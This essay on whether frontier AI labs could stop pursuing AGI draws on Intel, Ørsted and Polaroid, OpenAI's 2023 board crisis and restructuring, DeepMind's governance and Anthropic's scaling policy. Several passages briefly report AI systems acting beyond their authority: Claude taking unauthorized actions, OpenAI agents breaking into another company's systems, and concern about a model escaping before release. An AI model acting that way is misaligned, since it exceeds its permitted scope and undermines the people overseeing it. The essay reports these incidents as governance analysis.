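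Nobody in those meetings had to decide that Intel should leave the memory business. By the time its leaders did decide, only one of its eight chip factories was making memory. According to Lécuyer, Burgelman concluded that middle managers had in effect left the DRAM market in 1983 and 1984. Burgelman and Grove later recommended this kind of system to other companies. According to Stanford GSB (1996), they thought it should put the burden of proof on managers who wanted to give up immediate profits for "strategic reasons".

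The rule applied to factories but not to research, where the leaders' beliefs still influenced decisions. Intel spent most of its research budget in the 1970s on memory. Its memory developers worked in a new building in Oregon, while its microprocessor designers had a corner of a production plant. Intel was therefore still investing in memory research while its factories were moving away from memory.

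Burgelman credited the margin rule with keeping Intel from escalating its commitment to memory, but allowed that the company might just have been lucky, according to *Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology and Organizational Change*, which tests his theory in a computer simulation. Intel's factories could at first switch fairly easily from DRAMs to other chips, and the planners couldn't have moved production otherwise.

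A frontier lab has a similar scarce resource in its computing power, which it divides between training new models, running existing ones for customers, and safety research. In *Strategy Is Destiny*, Burgelman distinguishes a company's official strategy from what it actually does. How a lab divides its computing power is therefore better evidence of whether its goal is changing than its mission statement is. If existing models earned more per chip than new ones would, a lab could drift away from AGI without its board voting for the change. It could drift away from safety research in the same way, and just as easily.

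Intel's rule also worked because the bad news appeared in the numbers the planners were using. Since the danger from AI doesn't show up in a lab's accounts, a lab that wanted to allocate resources according to the evidence of danger would need a rule based on some other measure.

### Grove's question to Moore

Until mid-1984, Intel's sales of other products covered its losses on memory chips. "We persevered because we could afford to," Grove wrote. Then demand fell across the industry, and Intel's managers spent a year arguing about whether to build a giant memory factory, invent a more advanced memory chip, or look for a niche that the Japanese companies would leave alone.

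In mid-1985 Grove asked Moore, who was then chief executive, what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them both out. Moore replied at once, "He would get us out of memories." Grove asked why the two of them shouldn't walk out of the door, come back in and do it themselves.

Moore's quick reply suggests that he already had the information he needed. Predicting what a stranger would do was much easier than proposing that his own company abandon memory, its founding product. *The education of Andy Grove* (Tedlow, 2005) describes Grove as stepping outside himself and looking at Intel as a teacher would look at a case study. The replication of Staw's experiment points to a related explanation. People favour a choice less when they have inherited it, and an imagined successor would have inherited all of Intel's earlier choices.

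Grove's story is probably tidier than the events were. He told it about ten years later, after the decision had made him famous, and by 1985 Intel's planners had already done much of the work of moving the company out of memory chips. The question may mainly have helped Grove and Moore admit what they already knew.

Intel's leaders struggled to carry out the decision to leave the memory business. The company told its staff about the exit on 10 October 1985, according to The Chip Letter's *Intel's Transformation 2.0*, and took until mid-1986 to complete it. Grove at first had trouble saying plainly what he wanted. When he told a dinner of senior managers that he could imagine Intel without memory, "all hell broke loose". The head of the memory business still couldn't accept the decision after months of discussion and moved to another job. His replacement then persuaded Grove to let the group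 finish developing new memory products, although both knew Intel had no plans to sell them.

Grove said two beliefs behind this resistance were as strong as religious dogmas. One was that Intel needed memory chips to test new manufacturing methods before using them on more complicated products. The other was that customers would go elsewhere if Intel didn't sell a full range. But both were claims about consequences, and the second was easy to check. When the sales force told customers that Intel was leaving memory, the reaction was "a big yawn". Most had already found other suppliers, and some said the decision had taken a long time.

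The labs have a similar belief, that only a company at the frontier can do useful safety research or influence policy. They could test part of this belief by asking governments and outside researchers what they would still want from a lab that had stopped making its models more capable.

Tedlow reports that during the change Intel's profit fell from $198 million in 1984 to less than $2 million in 1985. In 1986 the company, which had employed 15,900 people in 1980, dismissed about 8,000 and lost more than $180 million, or $173 million by Rumelt's figure. The price war and the slump caused much of this damage, so leaving memory doesn't account for all of it. Grove thought the delay in leaving had made the damage worse, because Intel kept losing money and then had to make harsher cuts. Burgelman was less sure, and suggested that a faster exit might have been too abrupt for the company to absorb.

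Intel returned to profit in 1987 with a very successful new microprocessor, the 386. Lécuyer argues that Intel could not have recovered by leaving memory without also rebuilding its manufacturing, which it did largely by adopting Japanese methods.

### Ørsted sells its oil and gas

Ørsted was called DONG Energy until 2017, and DONG originally stood for Danish Oil and Natural Gas. *'Oil' and 'Gas' Are Out* (Dunn, 2019) describes the company as Denmark's state energy company. Over about a decade it built offshore wind farms and burned less coal, and by 2017 it had cut its carbon emissions by 52% from the 2006 level, according to Sustainable Brands' *DONG Energy Re-Emerging as Ørsted to Commemorate Oil, Gas Divestment*.

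DONG Energy decided in November 2016 to leave oil and gas production. In May 2017 it agreed to sell that business to INEOS, a chemicals company, for $1.05 billion, as CleanTechnica's *DONG Energy Changes Name To Ørsted In Wake Of Fossil Fuel Divestment* (2017) reports. It completed the sale on 29 September and three days later announced that it would rename itself after Hans Christian Ørsted, the Danish scientist who discovered electromagnetism.

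In the announcement, Ørsted (2017) gave both climate and cost as reasons for its change of direction. The chairman, Thomas Thune Andersen, called climate change one of the most serious challenges facing the world. The chief executive, Henrik Poulsen, said people would remember 2017 as the year offshore wind became cheaper than fossil fuels. The company had also been under financial pressure to change for some time. It had made a heavy loss in 2012, partly on gas, and Poulsen took over that year. The loss was probably a stronger trigger than any new climate finding, since the scientific case for cutting emissions was already well known.

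The Danish state still owned a majority of Ørsted's shares when the company sold its oil and gas business. A government can want wind farms for reasons of national policy, and it can wait longer than most investors for a return. The state could have blocked the sale. It isn't clear from the company's announcements whether the state pushed for the exit or only agreed to it, but the board would have found it much harder to leave oil and gas if its main owner had wanted to stay.

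It is therefore hard to say how much climate risk mattered on its own. The company said its earnings had risen considerably during the move to wind (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Danish company DONG Energy signals its shift to 100% renewable energy*, 2017), so over the period as a whole it did not have to choose between the climate and its profits. It did face a smaller version of that choice with its oil and gas fields. It could have closed them, but it chose the money and sold them to a company that could keep using them. About 430 employees moved to the buyer.

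If an AI lab sold its most advanced models and research to a competitor, it would have changed its own goal, but someone else would still be building superhuman AI. If the buyer were less careful, the sale would increase the danger, as the counterfactual argument implies. To reduce the danger, the lab would have to shut the work down or make sure that nobody else could continue it.

### Polaroid and the money in film

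Polaroid led the market for instant photography. Lecture slides by Davies for an MIT course report that its sales grew by 23% a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s. The company anticipated digital photography and invested in it early. It had a working digital camera prototype by the early 1990s but didn't sell one until 1996. It filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

*Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) explains this by the difference between what a company can do and what its managers believe about its business. Polaroid's managers compared cameras to razors and film to blades. A company can sell razors cheaply because customers keep buying blades, and one person at Polaroid summed up the plan as "we make money with the film".

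Polaroid's managers thought of cameras as razors and film as the blades. A digital camera uses no film, so they thought a good one would only destroy the company's income sooner. Polaroid's engineers could build the product, but its managers didn't believe in any way of making money from it. The same thinking influenced what the company looked for next, since they preferred ideas that would give customers something to keep buying.

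The belief was reasonable, because it had been true for decades. OpenAI's belief that it "must be on the cutting edge" may also have been true in 2018. A lab could become very good at making specialised medical tools and still treat them as a sideline if its leaders were convinced that money and influence come only from the most capable general model.

Such accounts deserve some suspicion, because a writer who knows that a company failed can search its records for a mistake. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova, 2023) notes that writers have treated Kodak, the film company, as a "canonical example" of failure and have tended to blame inertia. Polaroid might have gone bankrupt even if its managers had given up on film in 1992. Many companies were making digital cameras by the end of the 1990s, and phones later took over most of the market.

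### What made leaving possible

Intel and Ørsted each had another business to move into before they left the old one. Polaroid had a product, but not a business:

| | Intel | Ørsted | Polaroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Japanese price cuts, then a slump | Losses in 2012, cheaper wind power and concern about the climate | The arrival of digital photography |
| Substitute | Microprocessors, already profitable | Offshore wind, already growing | Digital cameras, with no accepted way to profit from them |
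| Who decided | Production planners in practice, then Grove and Moore | The company's leaders, with the state as majority owner | Managers who expected to earn money from film |
| When the company's identity changed | After the business | After the business | Too late to help |

*Technology, Identity, and Inertia Through the Lens of The Digital Photography Company* (Tripsas, 2009) defines an organisation's identity as what insiders and outsiders see as core to it. Intel and Ørsted changed their businesses before they changed their identities. Intel began to call itself a "microcomputer company" only after it had left the memory business, and the public took a few years to notice. Ørsted's chairman said that oil and gas were "no longer who we are" after the company had sold them.

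These cases suggest that a lab could build up another business while its staff still believe in AGI, though two cases can't establish that this order is necessary. Google DeepMind's work on proteins could in principle grow into such a business, as long as it didn't depend on ever more capable general models.

### Survivors and profits

Business schools teach Intel's exit from memory chips because Intel survived. Companies that left their founding business and failed in the new one make less popular case studies, so the famous examples don't show how often leaving works. Tedlow, who admires Grove, calls Intel's success "an anomaly, an outlier, a freak".

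Grove was as ready to question Intel's main product in the early 1990s as he had been in 1985, but this time leaving it would have been a mistake. He was tempted to replace the design behind Intel's microprocessors with a newer one that engineers across the industry found more elegant. "We almost wrecked the company," he said later. He gave way after two subordinates, Craig Kinnie and Dennis Carter, told him that the change would throw away one of the most profitable franchises in business.

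The more serious difficulty in applying these cases to AI is that all three companies were pursuing profit. Intel and Ørsted moved to businesses with better prospects, and Polaroid stayed with film because its managers thought the profit was there. DuPont also hoped to earn more from substitutes than it had from CFCs. A lab that gave up AGI would probably forgo profit, at least for some years, and its investors would have reason to object.

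That would make the methods that helped Intel work against the lab. Planners who followed a margin rule would assign computing power to whatever earned the most, however dangerous it was. Imagining a successor might not help either. Moore could answer Grove so quickly because both men knew Intel's board would want a new chief executive to stop the losses. If Altman or Amodei asked the same question, the answer would depend on who chose the successor. Investors would probably choose someone who would carry on building, but the people who would bear the risk might not.

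## OpenAI's non-profit board and DeepMind's bid for independence

OpenAI's founders did not want investors to choose who ran the company, so they gave that choice to the board of a non-profit. The board used this power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but within five days it had agreed to take him back. DeepMind's founders sold their lab to Google in 2014 and then spent years asking for similar protection, which they never got.

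### The promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety. So it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

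This promise is more precise than DuPont's or Amodei's because it includes a probability and a time limit. But OpenAI didn't say who would estimate the probability or decide whether the rival was careful enough to deserve help, so both judgements fall to OpenAI. It would also have to estimate a rival's progress without seeing most of the rival's research. Suppose OpenAI gave a rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and gave itself 65%. The rival would have passed the suggested trigger, but OpenAI could reasonably answer that the promise didn't apply because it expected to build AGI first.

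Keeping the promise wouldn't stop AGI either. OpenAI would leave the race and help the leader to finish.

It is disputed whether the promise still stands. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, because the principles it published that April don't include the promise. But in those principles Altman neither mentions nor withdraws the Charter, and he commits to being open about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change. The full Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June 2026.

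OpenAI has a legal reason to keep the Charter public. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that its business would publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use to carry out the mission. The promise therefore formally remains, although nothing in the agreement clearly prevents OpenAI from rewriting it.

### What the board could do

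In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the non-profit, to raise money from investors. By November 2023 the non-profit's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked at OpenAI. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. These three held no shares in OpenAI. Microsoft, OpenAI's most important backer, had no seat on the board.

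In a statement that month, OpenAI (2023) called the non-profit "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". The board could legally dismiss the chief executive, and it could presumably have ordered the company to stop working towards AGI. But the company relied on Microsoft and other investors for money, on Microsoft for computing power, and on several hundred employees who could resign.

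### Five days in November 2023

Much of the evidence about what led to the dismissal comes from a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and provided most of its early funding. The case went to trial in spring 2026. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the process began when Sutskever told her of his concerns about Altman. Sutskever then wrote a memo for the board in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Toner attributed the dismissal to a pattern relating to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", rather than to any single cause.

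On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They said, without giving examples, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for them to do their job. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

Over the weekend the directors negotiated with Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. They also approached Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, according to a source quoted in Palazzolo's *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*. Amodei quickly turned down the job. Sutskever later recalled that the merger talks were extremely brief and that he had been very unhappy about them. Joining a safety-minded competitor resembles what OpenAI had promised in its Charter, but there is no public evidence that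 the directors had that promise in mind.

By early Monday the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. A few hours before the stock market opened, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced he had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group (Shontell, 2023, *The OpenAI saga is far from over*).

Meanwhile, OpenAI's staff were signing a letter to the board. "Your actions have made it obvious that you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI," they wrote, as quoted in Gulf News. They demanded that every director resign and that Altman return. Otherwise they might leave for Microsoft, which had "assured us there are positions for all OpenAI employees", according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. More than 500 people had signed by Monday morning. By the end of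 the day, 747 of the 770 employees, or 97%, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

Many employees also stood to lose money. The investment firm Thrive Capital, and possibly others, had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was to close in early December, and the buyers hadn't yet sent the money. Shontell judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. She had also heard that one of the venture capital firms helped draft the letter.

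Late on Tuesday 21 November, Pacific time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. Altman regained his board seat the following March.

### What the dispute was about

The directors never voted on whether OpenAI should build AGI or slow down. The new board had the law firm WilmerHale investigate Altman's dismissal, and the firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI's published summary, the old board dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had the authority to dismiss him, but that his conduct didn't require it. It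 also found that they had acted quickly, without warning important people or giving Altman a chance to respond, and hadn't expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

The review's account of the cause of the dismissal matches the old board's announcement and Toner's testimony. Readers might otherwise distrust that account, because the new board paid for the review and published only a summary.

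Safety was still a background concern. In 2024 McCauley and Toner warned in The Economist against letting AI companies govern themselves. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that the new board cited the review in reply. At the trial McCauley testified to growing doubts about whether the non-profit was really overseeing the business at a time when, for AI safety, "the stakes were going to get a lot higher", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). These accounts are compatible, because the directors didn't have to think any particular model was dangerous to worry that Altman might not tell them if one was. A board in that position can't judge whether to stop, much as the scientists at Los Alamos couldn't act on German papers that Groves controlled.

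Sutskever recalled under oath that OpenAI's executives had told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner, he said, replied with something to the effect that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he didn't think OpenAI was in them. The exchange came close to the question of whether anyone should build AGI, but it was about whether the company should survive.

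The crisis therefore tested the board's power to make an unpopular decision, but gave little evidence of whether the board would ever have wanted to stop. California Insider reports that Altman later said the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this "its own kind of governance failure". Questioned at the trial, he pointed out that the old board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. He was right about the procedure, but nearly the whole staff had threatened to leave before the board rehired him.

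A board that decided to give up AGI might face a worse revolt than the one over Altman's replacement, because many people would lose their jobs and much of the value of their shares. When the board replaced Altman, everyone else still had the same job.

But 97% may be too high an estimate of how many would leave over a decision to stop. Sutskever testified that he had changed sides to save OpenAI from destruction. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety there, told the jury she signed because she feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. This is the labs' counterfactual argument applied to a chief executive. People with such motives might have backed a board that showed them evidence of serious danger, but in November 2023 the directors had shown the staff almost nothing.

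### The 2025 restructuring

In 2024 OpenAI proposed to remove its business from the non-profit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, had authority over its charitable assets. After they objected, OpenAI agreed to keep the non-profit in charge and completed a revised plan on 28 October 2025.

The non-profit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI says in *Our structure* that the Foundation held a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, when the deal closed. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation can acquire more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

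The Foundation's control doesn't depend on the size of its stake. A special class of stock gives it the sole right to appoint the directors of the business, and it can replace them at any time. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI also accepted these conditions:

- On safety and security, directors of the business may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
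- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk limits would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, can't be a director of the business but can attend its board meetings and see its directors' information.
- Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, would hold no seat on the board of the business.

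In the agreement with California, OpenAI added that the committee would have "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or a change in the business's mission. The attorney general can hire experts to examine such a change at the Foundation's expense. OpenAI can't cancel the agreement alone, and disputes over it go to a court in San Francisco.

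Critics doubt that the two boards are separate enough. Every Foundation director except Kolter initially sat on both. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen calls the Foundation's control "illusory", because the non-profit has never imposed its values on the business. One could answer that the non-profit's board tried to in 2023 when it fired Altman, but he returned within days.

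The Foundation's wealth also depends on the company. Taylor (2025) writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that the more "OpenAI succeeds as a company", the more the Foundation's stake will be worth. He says the Foundation will first put $25 billion into health and protecting society from AI risks. If a decision to abandon AGI halved the company's value, the Foundation would lose $65 billion at the 2025 price, more than twice that commitment. The rule against considering shareholders' interests is meant for such a case, but a director could sincerely think the lost money would have served the mission by paying for cures.

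OpenAI also gave up its cap on investors' returns in the restructuring. *Planning for AGI and beyond* had listed the cap, along with the Charter's promise to assist a rival, among the features of OpenAI's structure meant to keep its incentives sound. The cap was supposed to give the company less reason to risk releasing something catastrophic. All shareholders now own ordinary stock, whose value can rise without limit.

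Musk's lawsuit left the legality of these changes largely unsettled. He argued that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust by restructuring so that the non-profit no longer had sole control (Fortune, 2026). After two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman*).

It is also unclear whether the Foundation could permanently give up AGI. Its directors must act "in support and furtherance of the Mission", and they could argue that no AGI is better for humanity than a harmful one. Others could reply that a body whose purpose is beneficial AGI can't decide that there should never be any. Delaware's attorney general, who legally represents the non-profit's beneficiaries ("all of humanity"), might have to take a side.

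### The mission in the tax filings

OpenAI's non-profit must describe its mission in its yearly tax return, and the tax authority can check its conduct against that description. The headline of Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, adds that the company removed the word "safely" when it restructured. The returns for 2016 to 2024 that Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared do show the word disappearing, but they contain six wordings and so only five changes. These are the ones that matter most here:

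| Return for | What OpenAI would do | Safety | Financial return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Advance digital intelligence and help the world build AI | The AI should be safe | No need to generate one |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI itself | Develop and responsibly deploy safe AI | No need to generate one |
| 2022 | As in 2021 | Adds that the AI "safely benefits humanity" | No need to generate one |
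| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The word "safely" appeared only in the tax returns for 2022 and 2023, although earlier versions mentioned safety in other ways. OpenAI's Charter had also contained almost the same sentence as the 2024 version since 2018. This edit alone is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI came to care less about safety.

The press paid less attention to two other statements that OpenAI removed. OpenAI no longer tells the tax authority that it is free from the need to make money, a change that matters more to a board that might have to give up a profitable project. It has also stopped describing its mission as building general-purpose AI, which makes the mission a little more compatible with letting others build it.

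### DeepMind's years of negotiation

DeepMind's founders also worried about who would control AGI. When they sold the lab to Google in January 2014, for a reported $400 million to $650 million, Google promised to set up an ethics board. But Google owned the lab, so the board could restrain the lab only as far as Google allowed.

The founders later sought legal independence. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Singh (2021) in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, DeepMind's leaders proposed options including a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups. They reportedly argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. Google, which was paying for DeepMind's large losses, replied that independence made no sense after it had put in so much money.

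In April 2021 Google ended the talks. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. The combined lab, run by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, is even less separate from Google than DeepMind was in 2021.

Google's management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet, now have the final say over whether DeepMind keeps building AGI. Hassabis can try to persuade them or resign. Nothing public suggests that anyone outside the company could overrule them, and it isn't clear what has become of the ethics board.

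One advantage of this arrangement is that Alphabet's leaders could probably enforce a decision to stop, whereas OpenAI's directors couldn't carry out their decision in 2023. Alphabet has its own money and data centres and earns most of its income from other businesses. Researchers might leave for rivals, but they couldn't take Google's computers with them. However, Alphabet's directors have shareholders who expect a return on AI, while OpenAI's directors had a duty to put humanity before profit.

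### Would OpenAI's new structure hold?

OpenAI's defenders can fairly reply that its present rules are much stronger than those of 2023. The safety committee has written powers, directors must set aside profit when they decide on safety, and two attorneys general are watching. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that followed the restructuring, quotes Delaware's attorney general as saying, "we are not shy to go into the courtroom". The new directors also know what happened to their predecessors. They could prepare a decision properly, persuade senior staff before announcing it, and publish their evidence.

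But the old board didn't fail for lack of legal authority. WilmerHale found that it was entitled to dismiss Altman, and he returned anyway. The new rules will help most against managers who ignore the board or directors who want to put profit first, and much less against employees who can leave or investors who can withhold money.

If the committee halted a new model's release because it thought nobody could control the model, the 2025 agreements would require the company to obey. But the explicit power to halt covers only releases, so the company could keep training the model while it looked for a fix, unless the committee also used its broader approval right to stop the training. This limit would matter a great deal if the model might escape before release.

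If the committee went further and said OpenAI should give up superhuman AI altogether, the Foundation's directors would have to support it against management. Most of them initially sat on the board of the business as well. Employees could threaten to join a competitor, as they did in 2023, and investors could refuse to put in more money. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 didn't test whether the structure could withstand such pressure, because the company resumed work within about two weeks each time. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps elect that company's board, hasn't faced such a test either.

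The Foundation's directors might then resign under pressure, as their predecessors did. California's 21-day notice rule covers changes in control of the business, but not changes to the Foundation's board. Delaware's attorney general must receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which may or may not include new directors. So directors who decided to stop could lose their seats within a week, as Toner and McCauley did. The Foundation would keep all its legal powers, and the new directors could use them to start again.

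## Anthropic's dropped pause commitment and delayed training run

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to stop in 2023, but no written rule about when to use it. Anthropic had adopted such a rule two months before the OpenAI crisis, promising to pause whenever its models became too powerful for its safeguards. It withdrew the promise in February 2026. In November it delayed a training run, although no rule required it to.

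### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) made the promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defines a series of AI Safety Levels, modeled on the rules that require laboratories to take stricter precautions with deadlier germs. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was at level 2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but could not yet cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tests of whether it could copy itself and survive without human help.

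Each level required stronger security and stricter testing. If Anthropic became able to build models before it could meet those requirements, it would "pause the scaling" or delay the release of new models. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement from the same year, calls this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

The promise set conditions on development. Anthropic wrote that its goal was "not to prohibit development of these models" but to make them safe to use. Still, unlike DuPont's pledge, the promise specified test results and what the company would do about them.

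In 2023, Anthropic refused to use the risks from rivals' models as a reason to lower its own safety levels. In a footnote, the company said it would judge its models against a world without other advanced AI. If rivals' models posed a catastrophic risk, it said, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

### Why Anthropic withdrew it

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are demanding. For example, a developer whose AI could greatly speed up AI research should be able to argue convincingly that even a powerful state couldn't steal the model. But Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

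Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the announcement. First, its tests were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

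Two of these are odd reasons for dropping a promise to pause. If a company can't tell whether its model is dangerous, and can't protect it from thieves if it is, then it can build models that it can't make safe, which is exactly the situation the promise was written for.

The argument about rivals explains the decision better. Anthropic wrote that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The Next Web quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described "has not yet arisen", but it withdrew the promise because it expected keeping it would one day do harm.

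Anthropic changed the wording of its commitment and published its reasons, which was more honest than keeping the wording and quietly asking for more evidence, as DuPont did with its pledge. Anthropic could have technically kept its commitment by defining levels 4 and 5 so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Many people who had relied on the promise were angry anyway. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who helped develop the idea of such policies, defended the change in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal and that he had hoped companies' policies would become a minimum standard for regulation. In the discussion of the post, he noted that he had earlier suggested "escape clauses", which would free a company from its commitments if a rival that ignored them was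 close to building something more capable. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus's crew bound him so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. The critic thought that a policy a company can change at any time doesn't count as a commitment.

The critics seem right about how the promise sounded. As late as March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky is right that the company had always said it would revise the policy. But if its leaders can revise the policy whenever they disagree with the result, the company will pause only when they already think pausing is a good idea.

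Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases. It will hold back a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could double the speed of AI progress, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its serious competitors can make such an argument about their own models, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. According to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026), the company added in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, as any company is.

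### Slowing down without a rule

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a mechanism to let labs pause together. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the mechanism could work only if both the United States and China took part, and the proposal was part of a long effort to build a story about safety that strengthens Anthropic's market position.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that over the summer Anthropic temporarily stopped some training and suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after three incidents.

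Then, in September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, which could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable ones. OpenAI's agents had also broken into another company's systems that July. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangerous ones. By 2026 the models were good enough to learn from, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

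This was a real reconsideration, since Amodei changed his position because of evidence he named. But he reconsidered only the pace, and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He came closest to questioning the goal when he wrote that labs must pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

In Part 2, on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and its alignment work, which aims to make models behave as people intend. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance the frontier to projects such as alignment. No incident had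 prompted the delay.

According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, the company will also try out a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research to make later models more capable. If a new generation takes six months, the wait would lengthen the cycle by about 8%. Amodei calls the wait a small first step.

| Date | What Anthropic did | Kind of change |
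|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind | Stricter conditions |
| February 2026 | Withdrew the promise to pause alone | Looser conditions |
| June 2026 | Called for a way to pause together | None yet, but it would make a joint change of pace possible |
| Summer 2026 | Paused some training and tests after incidents | Pace |
| September 2026 | Called for slower progress and admitted outside evaluators | Pace, with some new scrutiny |
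| November 2026 | Delayed pre-training, moved staff and adopted the 14-day wait | Pace |
| November 2026 | Said it would stop if it came to think safe AI impossible | A possible change of goal, with no finding named |

The November delay still counts in the company's favour. Anthropic gave up time in a close race although nothing had gone wrong and no rival had promised to do the same. In October the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had concluded from its share prospectus that it would slow down only if the whole industry did (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), but the delay proved him partly wrong within five weeks.

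### The case for building anyway

The counterfactual argument is that several companies can build powerful AI, so the others would carry on if Anthropic left. Its researchers would look for jobs at those companies, its customers would buy their models, and its suppliers would rent them the chips. The world would still get superhuman AI, but one of the more careful developers would not have helped build it.

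Amodei adds that a careful lab makes the others more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. The lab can also publish its safety methods, study the most dangerous models directly, and use its own AI to defend against AI that others have built carelessly.

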